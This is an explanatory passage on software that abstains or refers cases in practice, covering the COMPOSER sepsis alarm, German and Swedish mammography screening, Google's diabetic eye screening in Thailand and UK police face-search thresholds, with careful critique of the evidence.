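Distribution shift can suddenly increase the number of alerts. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) found that the share of patients who set off an Epic alert each day rose from 9% three weeks before their health system's first COVID-19 case to 21% three weeks after it. Total alerts rose by 43%, although the hospitals had 35% fewer patients. The University of Michigan switched its alerts off after nurses complained. The alerts hadn't necessarily become less accurate, because hospitals had cancelled routine surgery and the remaining patients were sicker.

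### From measurements to a risk score

Shashikumar, Wardi and colleagues (2021), in *Artificial intelligence sepsis prediction algorithm learns to say "I don't know"*, trained COMPOSER to predict sepsis 4 to 48 hours before doctors suspect it. Every hour, the program takes in up to 40 facts about a patient, such as heart rate, blood test results and age. It multiplies each measurement by a weight that depends on $\delta$, the number of hours since staff took it:

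$$w = 2\left(1 - \frac{1}{1+e^{-\alpha^2\delta/24}}\right)$$

Training sets a separate $\alpha$ for each kind of measurement. If $\alpha$ is 1, a fresh result has a weight of 1, a day-old result 0.54 and a two-day-old result 0.24. The program represents an average result as 0, so a smaller weight moves an old result towards the average. This design accounts for the age of each result but keeps the network from directly exploiting how often staff order tests, which depends on the hospital's habits as well as the patient's illness.

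A neural network then compresses the weighted measurements into 40 numbers, the patient's representation. COMPOSER compares this with stored representations of earlier patients, half of them septic and half not. If the new patient is too different from both groups, the output is "indeterminate". Otherwise, another network calculates a risk score between 0 and 1, and a score above the threshold raises an alert.

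### The conformal test

The comparison uses conformal prediction, which judges a new case by its rank among old ones. It needs a measure of how unusual each case is within a group. COMPOSER uses

$$\eta_i = -\sum_{j \ne i} \frac{H_i \cdot H_j}{\|H_i\|\,\|H_j\|}$$

where $H_i$ is a representation and the sum covers all the others in the group. Each fraction is a cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists of numbers point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. A case that resembles few of the others therefore gets a high $\eta$.

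Each group's p-value is the share of its stored examples that are at least as unusual as the new case. COMPOSER abstains if both p-values are 5% or less. If each group has 100 stored examples, it abstains when no more than five in each group are at least as unusual as the new case.

| New patient | Septic examples at least as unusual | Non-septic examples at least as unusual | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
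| A | 3 | 40 | Risk score |
| B | 12 | 1 | Risk score |
| C | 2 | 4 | Indeterminate |

Patient B looks more like the septic examples, but an alert still depends on the risk score.

Ranking provides a guarantee without assuming anything about the shape of the data. If a new case comes from the same source as the 100 stored ones, it is equally likely to take any of the 101 places from most to least unusual. It fails the test only in the first six places, so it fails with probability 6/101, or about 6%. The more common formula also counts the new case, which brings the probability just below 5%.

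Like Rejectron's limit on $\text{rej}_P$, this guarantee restricts only how often familiar cases are rejected. It doesn't limit how many strange cases pass or how many accepted cases the model gets wrong. Cosine similarity also ignores size, so the lists (1, 2) and (10, 20) count as identical. An extreme representation can therefore pass if its numbers are in familiar proportions.

The guarantee also requires the stored examples to be a random sample, and COMPOSER's are not. Shashikumar and colleagues selected them by how much data was missing and how wrong the model's prediction had been. They looked for cut-offs with the best combination of precision and sensitivity (the share of septic cases detected), giving more weight to sensitivity. So the test checks whether a patient resembles earlier patients who had little missing data and for whom the model's predictions were accurate.

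This makes the boundary much tighter. COMPOSER abstained on at least 13.6% of non-septic hours in all six patient groups in the study, including new patients from the training hospitals. With a random sample of stored examples, the rate for patients from the training hospitals should have been no more than about 6%. The tighter boundary reduces coverage but not training accuracy, because the team chose the stored examples after training the network.

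### Half a million stored records

The study covered 515,720 patients in intensive care units and emergency departments at two university health systems. The team trained COMPOSER on patients in San Diego and also tested it at Emory University in Atlanta. Across more than six million patient-hours, COMPOSER abstained on roughly 20% of non-septic hours and 8% of septic hours, meaning those when an alert would have been correct.

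After abstaining, COMPOSER checks the patient again an hour later, so it may still detect the case. Across the groups, it abstained in every septic hour for a median of 1.1% of septic patients. For the other septic patients, an abstention could delay the first warning.

At Emory, the team compared COMPOSER with a plain neural network that used the same number of inputs.

| | Intensive care, plain network | Intensive care, COMPOSER | Emergency, plain network | Emergency, COMPOSER |
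|---|---|---|---|---|
| False alarms per 1,000 patient-hours | 296 | 43 | 172 | 38 |
| Non-septic hours correctly classified | 67.0% | 90.7% | 82.1% | 94.7% |
| Precision | 23.0% | 24.3% | 13.0% | 13.4% |

False alarms fell by about 85% in intensive care and 78% in the emergency department. The boundary probably wasn't responsible for the whole reduction. In intensive care, COMPOSER produced 253 fewer false alarms per 1,000 hours and abstained on about a quarter of non-septic hours. Abstention could explain the whole improvement only if nearly every rejected hour would otherwise have had a false alarm. If the rejected hours were no more prone to false alarms than the rest, abstaining on them would have prevented only about 75. COMPOSER also differed from the plain network in how it weighted old measurements and how the team trained it.

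The precision figures also don't match the false alarm rates. If the plain network's 296 false alarms per 1,000 hours made up 77% of its alerts, it must have raised about 88 correct alerts in the same period, but only about 30 of every 1,000 hours were septic. The two sets of figures must therefore count alerts differently, which makes it hard to tell how much the staff would have gained.

Abstaining also didn't keep the alert threshold equally sensitive at both sites. The team set the threshold to catch 80% of septic hours in San Diego, but it caught 70.5% in Emory's emergency department.

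COMPOSER's advantage over Epic's original alarm depended on the department. Among later patients in San Diego, it raised 29 false alarms per 1,000 hours in intensive care, compared with 132 for Epic's. In the emergency department, it raised 47 compared with Epic's 50. Its precision there was lower, at 20.8% against 35.9%, but its alerts came earlier, a median of 2.1 hours before doctors ordered antibiotics instead of 0.6. These records end in February 2020, so they don't show how COMPOSER would have performed during the pandemic.

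### Deaths in two emergency departments

COMPOSER went live in San Diego's two emergency departments in December 2022. *Does AI-Driven Tool Improve Evidence-Based Care and Reduce Sepsis Mortality?* (Brooks, 2024) describes a nine-month silent run beforehand, in which the team reviewed its results on current patients and adjusted it. Once it was live, an alert appeared when a nurse opened the patient's record, while doctors saw only a small blue cross. The nurse could respond that no infection was suspected, that treatment was already in progress, or that a doctor needed to know immediately.

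*Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care* (Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues, 2024) reports an average of 235 alerts a month, or fewer than two per nurse. Nurses chose to notify a doctor after about 55% of them.

The program sent an alert only when the score was above the threshold, so an "indeterminate" result produced no alert. The patient received ordinary care, and the nurse got no prompt saying that the program had abstained. Shashikumar and colleagues had acknowledged that it wasn't obvious how users should treat indeterminate cases differently from low-risk ones. In Sisson's *Research looks at AI for early detection of sepsis*, a team member describes a planned revision that would prompt a nurse for new vital signs when the program was too uncertain.

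The deployment study compared 5,065 septic patients from the 705 days before the launch with 1,152 from the 145 days after it. After the launch, 9.5% died in hospital. A statistical model of the earlier months predicted that 11.4% would have died without the alarm, with a plausible range of 9.8% to 13.0%. The difference between 11.4% and 9.5% is 22 deaths.

The death rate before the launch was 10.3%, so more than half of the 1.9-point difference is a predicted rise that didn't happen. Some rise was reasonable to expect because the later period ran from December to April, and sepsis outcomes are worse in winter. But the observed fall of 0.8 points could easily be chance, so the result depends heavily on the prediction. The fall was statistically significant at only one of the two hospitals.

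It is hard to credit the alerts with saving all 22 lives, because there were only about 1,120 alerts in the whole period. COMPOSER's precision was between 20% and 25% in other tests in these departments, so at most about 280 of the alerts would have been correct. If those patients had the predicted death rate of 11.4%, about 32 of them would have died, and the alerts would have had to save more than two-thirds of them. The effect is more plausible if these patients were sicker than average, or if the launch made staff more watchful with everyone.

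The alarm may also have changed who counted as septic. The study counted patients as septic only if doctors ordered a blood culture and at least four days of antibiotics. If alerts led doctors to treat milder cases, the death rate could fall even if the alarm saved no one. The number of septic patients rose from 7.2 to 7.9 a day, while deaths among them stayed at about three every four days. Winter infections could also explain the extra patients. Measures of illness were similar in both periods, which is evidence against an increase in milder cases but doesn't rule it out.

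Boussina and colleagues didn't examine the effects on patients without sepsis, who would bear most of the harm from false alarms.

### The same model without its boundary

Even if the alarm saved lives, the study can't show that abstention helped. COMPOSER's launch introduced the risk score, alerts for nurses, staff training and the boundary all at once. Every emergency department in the health system used the alarm, which left none for comparison over the same months. A study in Lausanne, *An artificial intelligence-powered learning health system to improve sepsis detection*, did keep control wards. Deaths among patients its algorithm flagged fell only in the wards that used the system.

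Boussina and colleagues attribute a 75% reduction in false alarms to the boundary. But the 2021 article compared COMPOSER only with the plain network, a set of decision trees that used six vital signs, and Epic's alarm. It did not include a comparison with COMPOSER with the conformal test switched off.

A simple alert can apparently reduce deaths on its own. Patient Safety Learning's *Electronic sepsis screening among patients admitted to hospital wards* (2024) summarizes a randomized trial at five hospitals in Saudi Arabia. According to NEJM Journal Watch, the trial covered 45 wards and about 60,000 adults, and the alert notified the nurse and doctor when a patient met at least two of three criteria. Fewer patients died in hospital within 90 days on wards with the alert. The trial is stronger evidence than a before-and-after study, but it tested a checklist, not a model that abstains on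 unfamiliar patients.

Researchers could measure the boundary's effect on alerts by running the same trained COMPOSER on the same stored records with and without the conformal test. They would also need a third run without the test, using a higher threshold that produced as many alerts as the run with the test. If the run with the test caught more septic patients than this third run, the boundary would be improving detection in a way that a higher threshold can't. Measuring its effect on deaths would require a trial that assigned some departments or periods to each version.

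### A language model for borderline scores

*Development and prospective implementation of a large language model based system* (Shashikumar, Mohammadi and colleagues, 2025) adds a second check for uncertain predictions. If COMPOSER's score is above 0.75, the alert goes out as before. If it is between 0.5 and 0.75, Mixtral, an open language model, searches the doctors' notes for signs such as fever, jaundice or low urine output. A separate formula uses these signs to rank severe sepsis against 18 conditions that can resemble it. The system then sends an alert only if sepsis is among the top five and the notes suggest a bacterial infection.

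In a test on 754 current emergency visits, this raised precision from 25% to 58%, while sensitivity stayed at 71%. False alarms fell from 34 to 8.6 per 1,000 patient-hours. The gain came from combining the notes with a structured calculation. In an earlier test on stored records, when the team asked the language model directly whether a patient had sepsis, sensitivity was 34% and precision was 35%.

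However, the scoring favours the new system. An alert counted as correct if sepsis was among the top five diagnoses, but as false only if sepsis was ranked first. If the system ranked sepsis third for a patient who didn't have it, that could set off an alert in use but wouldn't count as a false alarm in the test. Some false alarms may still have been useful. Two doctors on the team reviewed 50 of them and agreed that 31 of the patients had a suspected bacterial infection at the time.

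The language model handles what Hendrickx and colleagues call ambiguity, not novelty. It receives patients with borderline scores, while patients the conformal test rejects have no score and don't reach the model. The system also ran silently, so nobody acted on its alerts and the evaluation couldn't measure any effect on patients.

Nobody appears to have published a randomized trial of COMPOSER or an independent replication of its effect on deaths. *Mortality and antibiotic timing in deep learning-derived surviving sepsis campaign risk groups* used COMPOSER's scores in a study of several hospitals, but only to sort patients into risk groups.

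*Medical Record Abstraction for Quality Improvement in Sepsis Care Using Artificial Intelligence* (Boussina, Allison and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomized trial of a different tool in the same two emergency departments. A language model checked whether doctors had followed the recommended steps for treating sepsis, and half of the doctors received quick feedback. Compliance was 83% for their patients and 70% for the other doctors' patients, with no significant difference in deaths. With 301 patients, the trial was too small to detect a modest difference in deaths, and some of the improvement in compliance may have been in record-keeping. It still weakens one argument for COMPOSER, whose deployment study found compliance of 53% instead of an expected 48% and suggested that this might explain the fall in deaths. The 2026 article also cites a systematic review that found no moderate- or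 high-quality evidence linking compliance with these steps to survival.

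## Screening software that hands images back: mammograms in Germany, eye photographs in Thailand

When COMPOSER abstained, patients stayed in ordinary hospital care, where staff would check on them again anyway. Screening programmes test people who mostly feel well and then send them home, so if the software can't give a result, either someone else has to read the image or the person has to come back. In Germany's breast screening programme, two radiologists were already going to read every mammogram, so an abstention added almost no burden. In Thai clinics that checked people with diabetes for eye damage, a patient might have to take a day off work and travel to another clinic after an abstention.

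### Three outputs for a mammogram

The German programme screens women aged 50 to 69. Two radiologists read each woman's images independently. If either sees something suspicious, they discuss the case with a head radiologist at a consensus conference, which decides whether to recall the woman for further tests. Only about six in 1,000 women turn out to have cancer, so radiologists spend much of their time on normal images.

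Leibig, Brehmer and colleagues proposed a method called decision referral in *Combining the strengths of radiologists and AI for breast cancer screening* (2022). Software from the Berlin company Vara gives each exam a score between 0 and 1. If the score is below a lower threshold, the software labels the exam normal. If it is above an upper threshold, the software treats the exam as suspicious and warns a radiologist who has judged it normal. If the score falls between the two, the software makes no prediction and the radiologist decides without help.

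This is the same design as the production-line monitor that sent its middle band of cases to a technician. But Leibig and colleagues chose their thresholds by testing pairs on stored exams, rather than by assigning a penalty to each kind of error. They looked for a pair that raised sensitivity (the share of cancers detected) without lowering specificity (the share of cancer-free exams correctly classified). They set the lower threshold so that 97% of cancers scored above it, and the upper one so that 98% of cancer-free exams scored below it.

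They then tested the software on 82,851 exams from two screening sites that had supplied no training data. The table also shows how the results change when the lower threshold moves and the upper one stays fixed.

| Who decides | Sensitivity | Specificity | Exams correctly labelled normal by software |
|---|---|---|---|
| One radiologist | 87.2% | 93.4% | none |
| Software alone | 84.6% | 91.3% | 91.3% |
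| Both, software labels more exams normal | 88.3% | 95.2% | 73.8% |
| Both, main thresholds | 89.8% | 94.3% | 63.0% |
| Both, software labels fewer exams normal | 91.0% | 93.3% | 44.5% |

The software alone had a sensitivity 2.6 percentage points lower than a radiologist's and a specificity 2.0 points lower. When the software handed some images back to the radiologist, their combined sensitivity was 2.6 points higher than the radiologist's alone, and their specificity was 1.0 point higher. Suppose 100,000 women attend and 600 of them have a cancer that screening can find. One radiologist would miss about 77 of the cancers and raise about 6,600 false alarms. The software alone would miss 92 and raise 8,600, while the combination would miss 61 and raise 5,700.

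Combining the software with radiologists works because the software makes most of its mistakes on exams it rates in the middle of its range. On a scale where guessing scores 0.5, it scored 0.951 over all exams and 0.982 on those it was confident about. It outperformed the radiologists on the confident exams, and the radiologists read the rest.

In the last three rows, as the software abstains more and labels fewer exams normal, sensitivity rises but specificity falls, because radiologists raise false alarms on some of the exams they get back.

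These results come from a simulation that combined the software's scores with decisions radiologists had already made. It assumed that radiologists would accept every confident prediction, including the wrong ones. It also compared the software with one radiologist, although the programme uses two. The data included only cancers that screening had found, so the two radiologists together had a sensitivity of 100% by definition. The simulation therefore could not count any cancers the software might have found that both radiologists had missed. Vara funded the study and employed several of the researchers.

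### Decision referral in twelve screening sites

Vara's software then went into use. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) reports the results of PRAIM, a study of 463,094 women at 12 German sites between July 2021 and February 2023. The exams were read by 119 radiologists, who could each use a viewer with the software or an ordinary one for any given exam. An exam counted as AI-supported if at least one of its two readers used the software.

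| Software's output | Share of exams | What a radiologist using the software sees | Median reading time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 56.7% | A "normal" tag in the list of exams | 16 seconds |
| No prediction | 41.7% | No tag and no warning | 30 seconds |
| Suspicious | 1.5% | A warning, but only after judging the exam normal | 99 seconds |

The software therefore abstained on about two in five exams. Radiologists read those exams as well as the ones it had tagged as normal, so nobody lost a human reading because of the software.

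After statistical adjustment, radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with the software and 5.7 without it, an increase of 17.6% with a plausible range of 5.7% to 30.8%. They recalled 37.4 women per 1,000 with the software and 38.3 without, a difference that could be due to chance. Among the women recalled with the software, 17.9% had cancer, compared with 14.9% of those recalled without it.

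Part of the increase may not be a benefit. Of the one extra cancer found per 1,000 women, about 0.6 was ductal carcinoma in situ, abnormal cells confined to the milk ducts, which may never become dangerous. Finding these cells earlier can save a woman's life or lead to treatment she never needed. Invasive cancers rose from 4.8 to 5.2 per 1,000, and that rise alone could be due to chance. Eisemann and colleagues expected to need two to three years of follow-up to learn whether fewer women develop cancer between screenings.

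### When radiologists chose to use the software

PRAIM wasn't randomized, and the radiologists' choices created a serious bias. They could see the "normal" tag in the list before opening an exam. Some read the tagged exams in the new viewer, which could show these one after another, and then switched to their usual software for the rest. They switched because, for much of the study, the new viewer couldn't enlarge all four images at once, and its annotations were awkward to display at a consensus conference with colleagues who used other software.

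As a result, the AI-supported group had a higher share of easy exams. The software had tagged 59.4% of exams in that group as normal, against 53.3% in the comparison group. This imbalance made the software look worse at finding cancer than it was.

The researchers learned of this during the study and changed their analysis. They estimated how likely each exam was to end up in the AI-supported group, given the pair of radiologists and whether the software had tagged it as normal. They then gave the most weight to exams that could easily have ended up in either group.

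The correction changed the results substantially. Before correction, radiologists found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with the software and 6.0 without, an increase of about 8%. They also recalled more women with the software, 44.5 per 1,000 against 38.4, so the small fall in recalls appears only after correction. Some correction was clearly necessary because radiologists differ in how often they recall women. Several alternative analyses also supported the result, including one that looked for an effect where none should exist and found almost none. But an unrecorded reason for choosing the viewer, such as a radiologist's impression of an exam after opening it, could still bias the result.

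PRAIM also doesn't isolate the effect of abstaining, because it compared selective software with no software, not with a version that made a prediction for every exam. COMPOSER's deployment study had the same limitation. For mammograms, the only direct comparison here is Leibig and colleagues' simulation.

### How radiologists responded to tags, warnings and silence

In the AI-supported group, the software classified 3,959 exams as suspicious. Radiologists had already judged 1,726 of these suspicious, so the software displayed a warning for the other 2,233. Radiologists accepted 1,077 of these warnings, or 48%. After the consensus conferences, 541 of the women were recalled and 204 had cancer.

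The simulation had assumed that radiologists would accept every warning. Some of the 1,156 rejected warnings were probably false alarms, but others may have flagged real cancers. Nobody could tell at the time, because the women didn't necessarily have further tests. Eisemann and colleagues write that the 204 cancers would otherwise have been missed, which may slightly overstate the benefit, since a second radiologist also read each exam and could have found some of them.

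Warnings appear only after a radiologist has formed an opinion, which limits the temptation to defer to the software. The "normal" tag is visible from the start, so it could make radiologists less careful. Among exams with that tag, radiologists found 20 cancers in 154,891 (13 per 100,000) when at least one of them used the software, and 25 in 107,164 (23 per 100,000) when neither did. The tag may have led them to overlook cancers, but the numbers are small and the radiologists in the two groups weren't the same. Both groups sent about 5% of tagged exams to a consensus conference, which suggests that radiologists using the software were still checking those exams for cancer.

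Exams that the software left without a "normal" tag led to a cancer diagnosis about 16 times per 1,000 in the AI-supported group, over 100 times the rate for tagged exams. The software had rated some of these untagged exams as suspicious and was uncertain about the rest, but radiologists couldn't tell the two kinds apart before giving an opinion. Leibig and colleagues had wanted to withhold the software's predictions on referred exams to avoid misleading radiologists, but when more than half the list is tagged "normal", a missing tag works as a mild warning. PRAIM didn't test whether radiologists would decide better if the software explicitly reported that it was uncertain, or if it hid the tags until they had finished.

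### Letting the software clear the normal exams

Eisemann and colleagues also calculated what would have happened if nobody had read the exams tagged as normal. Reading work would have fallen by 56.7% and recalls by 15%, and the radiologists would still have found 16.7% more cancers than those working without the software.

This arrangement would use the same thresholds, but a radiologist would no longer be able to catch a mistaken "normal". In the AI-supported group, radiologists recalled 1,905 women whose exams had the tag, and 20 of them had cancer. Clearing those exams automatically would have spared 94 women an unnecessary recall for each cancer it missed. Many people would reject that exchange, since a recall usually means some anxious days and more images. However, radiologists could spend the time saved on uncertain exams or on screening more women.

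The calculation can't include cancers that both the software and the radiologists missed. Those women would have gone home under either arrangement, so the automatic version wouldn't have made their outcome worse. But the missed cancers matter when judging how reliable the "normal" label is.

### A Swedish trial that varied the number of readers

MASAI, a randomized trial in Sweden, gives stronger evidence about software in breast screening, but its software hardly ever abstained. In the trial, described in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025), a program called Transpara scored each exam from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the exams that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10, which were 7.2% of the total. In the comparison group, two radiologists read every exam without the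 software.

The two approaches treat doubtful exams differently. In Germany, an exam with a middling score goes to two radiologists, who get no prediction from the software. In Sweden, an exam that scored 8 went to one radiologist, who could see the score and, after a first look, marks on the suspicious areas. The Swedish score determined how much human attention each exam got, with the most going to the exams that looked worst. The software didn't set aside uncertain exams. It failed to score 0.7% of exams, mostly because of software faults, and those went to two radiologists as usual.

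The Swedish team, Hernström and colleagues, also wanted the scores to influence the radiologists, hoping that low scores would make them raise fewer false alarms and high scores would make them miss fewer cancers. Radiologists were told to recall women in the top 1% of risk unless the finding was obviously false, but they recalled women after only 38.9% of the exams in that category, so they were far from following the software automatically.

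The trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to screening with or without the software. With it, radiologists found 338 cancers, compared with 262 without it, raised 772 false alarms, compared with 765, and did 44.2% fewer readings. The extra cancers were mainly small invasive ones that hadn't spread to the lymph nodes, and detection of the least aggressive form of carcinoma in situ didn't increase.

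In *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) followed the women to see who developed cancer between screenings. The number of these interval cancers is a better measure of harm than the number of cancers found at screening, because it includes cancers that screening missed.

| | With software | Without software |
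|---|---|---|
| Share of cancers detected at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Cancer-free women correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |

Interval cancers were 12% less common with the software, but the plausible range is from 35% fewer to 18% more. The researchers designed the trial to rule out an increase of 20% or more, and it did. This is good evidence that most exams don't need a second radiologist when software like this supports the first one, but it isn't evidence that the software prevented interval cancers.

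The higher detection rate may be less impressive than it looks. The rates work out to about 82 interval cancers with the software and 93 without. If there had been 93 in both groups, the detection rate would still have risen from 73.8% to 78.4%, because radiologists found 76 more cancers at screening. Most of the improvement therefore comes from cancers that wouldn't have appeared before the next screening. Many of these would probably have become dangerous later, but some might never have. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, a position paper from an expert panel, interprets the small invasive cancers more confidently, as a sign of clinical benefit rather than overdiagnosis, the detection of cancers that would never have caused harm.

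Other trials used software differently. The review *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* describes one that replaced one of two radiologists with software and found about 4% more cancers. In Korea, where a single radiologist reads each exam, another trial found 13.8% more with the software's help. The review combines these with the Swedish trial to get an average increase of 13%, but advises against using that figure because the trials addressed different questions.

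### A fifth of the eye photographs refused

Diabetes can damage the blood vessels of the retina and cause blindness if nobody catches the damage early. Thailand had about 4.5 million people with diabetes and only 200 retina specialists when Google tested its screening software there. According to *Google’s medical AI was super accurate in a lab*, an article in MIT Technology Review, the health ministry wanted to screen 60% of these patients every year.

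*A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics* (Beede, Baylor and colleagues, 2020) describes how the clinics worked before they had the system. Nurses photographed patients' eyes and emailed the normal-looking photographs to an eye doctor in batches covering several weeks. The doctor usually replied within one to two weeks. Some nurses sent abnormal-looking photographs by instant message and got an answer in days, or occasionally hours. Most nurses could recognize disease but not judge its severity.

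Google's software could produce a result in less than ten minutes. Its developers had trained it on high-quality photographs and designed it to refuse any below a quality threshold. These refusals are closer to novelty rejection than to the German software's abstentions, because the software was refusing photographs unlike its training images rather than ones it was unsure how to diagnose. At the 11 clinics in the study, nurses photographed dozens of patients an hour, often in poor light. The MIT Technology Review article reports that the software refused more than a fifth of the images.

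That is a smaller share than the 41.7% of mammograms on which Vara's software made no prediction, but it caused far more trouble. Clinic staff told patients whose photographs were refused to see a specialist at another clinic on another day, which was hard for those who had no car or couldn't easily leave work. Nurses were frustrated, especially when they saw no sign of disease and thought the trip was unnecessary. Some spent time retaking or editing photographs to get them past the threshold. Slow internet added to the delays, and one nurse described screening only ten patients in two hours while others had been waiting since 6 a.m.

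Under the old system, an eye doctor would have looked at a poor photograph before the patient had to travel. Automatic referral skipped that step. If Thailand had screened 60% of its patients with this software and referred a fifth of them because of poor photographs, it would have made 540,000 such referrals a year, or 2,700 for each retina specialist. Other eye doctors could have seen some of these patients, but they would also have had to see everyone whose photograph showed disease.

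A stricter quality threshold makes the software's results more reliable, and its drawbacks look small if nobody counts the extra journeys patients make. In the terms of Chow's rule, the designers had set the threshold as if a rejection were a minor burden, when it was a heavy one for patients and nurses. Beede and colleagues found a tension between the image quality the software required and what clinics with limited resources could produce.

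### Putting a person back between refusal and referral

Beede (2020), in *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center*, explains that the researchers changed the procedure during the study. Eye specialists began to review photographs that the software rejected, together with the patients' medical records, instead of referring every patient automatically. This could work because people can sometimes read a photograph that the software can't. The change reduced unnecessary travel, missed work and anxiety, although Beede doesn't give numbers.

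Whether a refused photograph should lead to a referral depends partly on how often patients with such photographs have serious disease. *Prevalence of diabetic retinopathy and diabetic macular edema* studied a screening programme for American Indians and Alaska Natives. It followed up 799 patients whose photographs human readers couldn't grade and who had a full eye exam within a year. At most about 6% had sight-threatening disease, which was not much higher than the rate among other patients. If Thailand were similar, about 12 of every 200 patients with refused photographs would have badly needed the trip, and the other 188 would have travelled without having such disease.

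Other eye problems strengthen the case for referral. Cloudy eyes and small pupils spoil photographs, and both become more common with age. *Diabetic Retinopathy Assessment Variability Among Eye Care Providers* states that 50% of patients with ungradable photographs have a significant eye condition of some kind. The two findings are compatible, because a cataract can ruin a photograph without any damage from diabetes. A programme looking only for diabetic damage could reasonably send fewer of these patients to a specialist than one looking for any treatable eye disease.

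Waiting for the next screening is the easiest fallback, but some patients' photographs are ungradable again. *Diabetic retinopathy at diagnosis of type 2 diabetes in Scotland* reports on 3,567 people who had ungradable photographs at their first screening. At the next one, 61.6% had no diabetic damage, 10.0% had some and 28.4% again had ungradable photographs. Scotland's programme examines such patients with a slit lamp, a microscope for looking into the eye, instead of repeating the photograph.

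A clinic can also prevent many refusals by widening the pupils with eye drops before taking photographs. *Diagnostic test accuracy of diabetic retinopathy screening by physician graders* tested this with doctors reading images from a hand-held camera, and counted every ungradable image as a referral. One doctor correctly cleared 70.4% of healthy eyes without drops and 89.2% with them. Per 1,000 healthy eyes, unnecessary referrals fell from 296 to 108. The share of diseased eyes referred also fell slightly, from 82.7% to 79.3%, perhaps because some had been referred without drops only because the image was bad. Drops take extra time, but much less than a visit to another clinic.

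### Refusal rates since the Thai study

High refusal rates also occur outside Thailand and with software other than Google's. *Customizing AI‐based screening with real‐world data* reports on 1,716 patients who had their eyes photographed for diabetic screening. The program IDx-DR couldn't analyse the photographs of 25.5% of them. Another 7.8% had no usable set of photographs to begin with, so only two-thirds of the patients got a result.

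A second program, RetCAD, advised excluding one or both eyes of just 7.0% of the patients because of image quality, and scored even those. Much of the difference must come from the programs' rules, since both programs were applied to the same patients. IDx-DR needs four photographs of specified parts of the retina, while RetCAD accepted whatever photographs were available. RetCAD's higher coverage is useful only if its scores are accurate on the extra patients, who are likely to include the hardest cases. Human readers also disagree about image quality. In *Diabetic Retinopathy Assessment Variability Among Eye Care Providers*, individual readers called between 3% and 27% of images ungradable.

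Google's software did well in a larger study in Thailand, *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* (Raumviboonsuk, Nganthavee and colleagues, 2022), which tested it on 7,651 patients at nine clinics. It detected 91.4% of the cases that threatened a patient's sight, compared with 84.8% for the retina specialists who checked every image as a precaution, and the two had almost the same specificity. Clinics referred 31.5% of the patients for diabetic damage, ungradable photographs or poor eyesight. The referral rate alone therefore can't show whether the software was finding disease or passing on photographs it couldn't read. The study also excluded patients whose eyes nobody could photograph, who would have needed a fallback most.

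Specialists reading photographs remotely would have missed about 15% of the serious cases, so sending them the photographs that the software refused doesn't guarantee a right answer. The poorest photographs are probably also harder to read than average. But this fallback is fast and cheap, and the specialist can still refer the patient.

Neither Thai study established whether the software saved anyone's sight. *Artificial intelligence deployment in diabetic retinopathy* (Yuan and Lee, 2022), a comment on the larger study, describes several expected benefits as "implied but unproven", including that patients who get an immediate result will be more likely to attend a referral. It also points out that specialist care may not be available after a referral. Patients without access to that care could go untreated whether the software refuses their photograph or diagnoses them correctly.

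## Stricter thresholds in use: police face searches and content removal at Meta

Patients and nurses in the Thai clinics couldn't change the software's quality threshold, but the organization that runs such a system usually can. In 2024, UK police chiefs raised the threshold for matching faces to custody photographs and reversed the decision a month later. In January 2025, Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, announced that it would raise the confidence level required for its software to remove a post. Both wanted fewer false positives, but the number of correct results also fell in both cases.

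### What a face search returns

When police have a picture of someone they can't name, such as a frame from a security camera, they can search for the face among about 19 million photographs of people detained at police stations. They run about 25,000 searches a month, according to the *Summary* (2025) from the Home Office, the ministry in charge of policing. The software scores how closely each stored photograph resembles the picture and lists the best matches that reach a threshold. A trained operator then compares the faces. If the operator confirms a match, an investigating officer reviews it and looks for other evidence.

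If the person's photograph isn't in the database, every match on the list is wrong. A threshold lets the software return an empty list instead of listing somebody every time. An empty list is a kind of abstention, after which police identify the person some other way or not at all.

*Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) reports a test of this software by the National Physical Laboratory, the UK's measurement institute. The test used photographs of 401 volunteers from acting agencies and the police cadets, and about 180,000 real custody photographs, divided equally between Asian, Black and White women and men. The researchers ran 3,513 searches for people who were in the collection and 3,914 for people who weren't. With no threshold, the right person came first in all but three of the 3,513 searches. The table shows the results with a threshold.

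| Threshold | Right person found | False match, all | False match, Black women | False match, White women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 32.6% | 71.6% | 14.9% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 13.1% | 38.5% | 3.2% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 2.7% | 9.9% | 0.1% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.2% | 1.2% | 0.0% |
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The last three columns show how often a search for someone outside the collection still returned a match. At a threshold of 0.80, the rate was 5.5% for Black people, 4.0% for Asian people and 0.04% for White people. It was higher for women than for men, and higher for people in their twenties (5.2%) than for those over 41 (0.1%).

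If police ran 1,000 searches for people in the collection and 1,000 for people outside it, raising the threshold from 0.80 to 0.85 would avoid 25 false matches and lose 16 correct ones. Raising it again to 0.90 would avoid only two more false matches and lose another 55 correct ones. On these photographs, 0.85 looks like a good compromise. The 0.90 threshold also affects groups unequally, since the software found 99.0% of the Asian men in the collection at that setting but only 83.0% of the Black men.

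### Why the gap between groups can grow

As the threshold rises from 0.70 to 0.80, the difference between the false match rates for Black and White women shrinks from 57 percentage points to 10, but the ratio between them grows from about five to nearly 100. The second ratio is very uncertain because the software made almost no false matches for White women at 0.80. A stricter threshold can therefore reduce false matches for everyone, but by a much larger proportion for some groups than for others.

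Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2021) studied this problem in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*. They described each prediction by its margin, which is the model's confidence, with a positive sign if the prediction is correct and a negative sign if it is incorrect. A threshold removes predictions with margins close to zero, both correct and incorrect.

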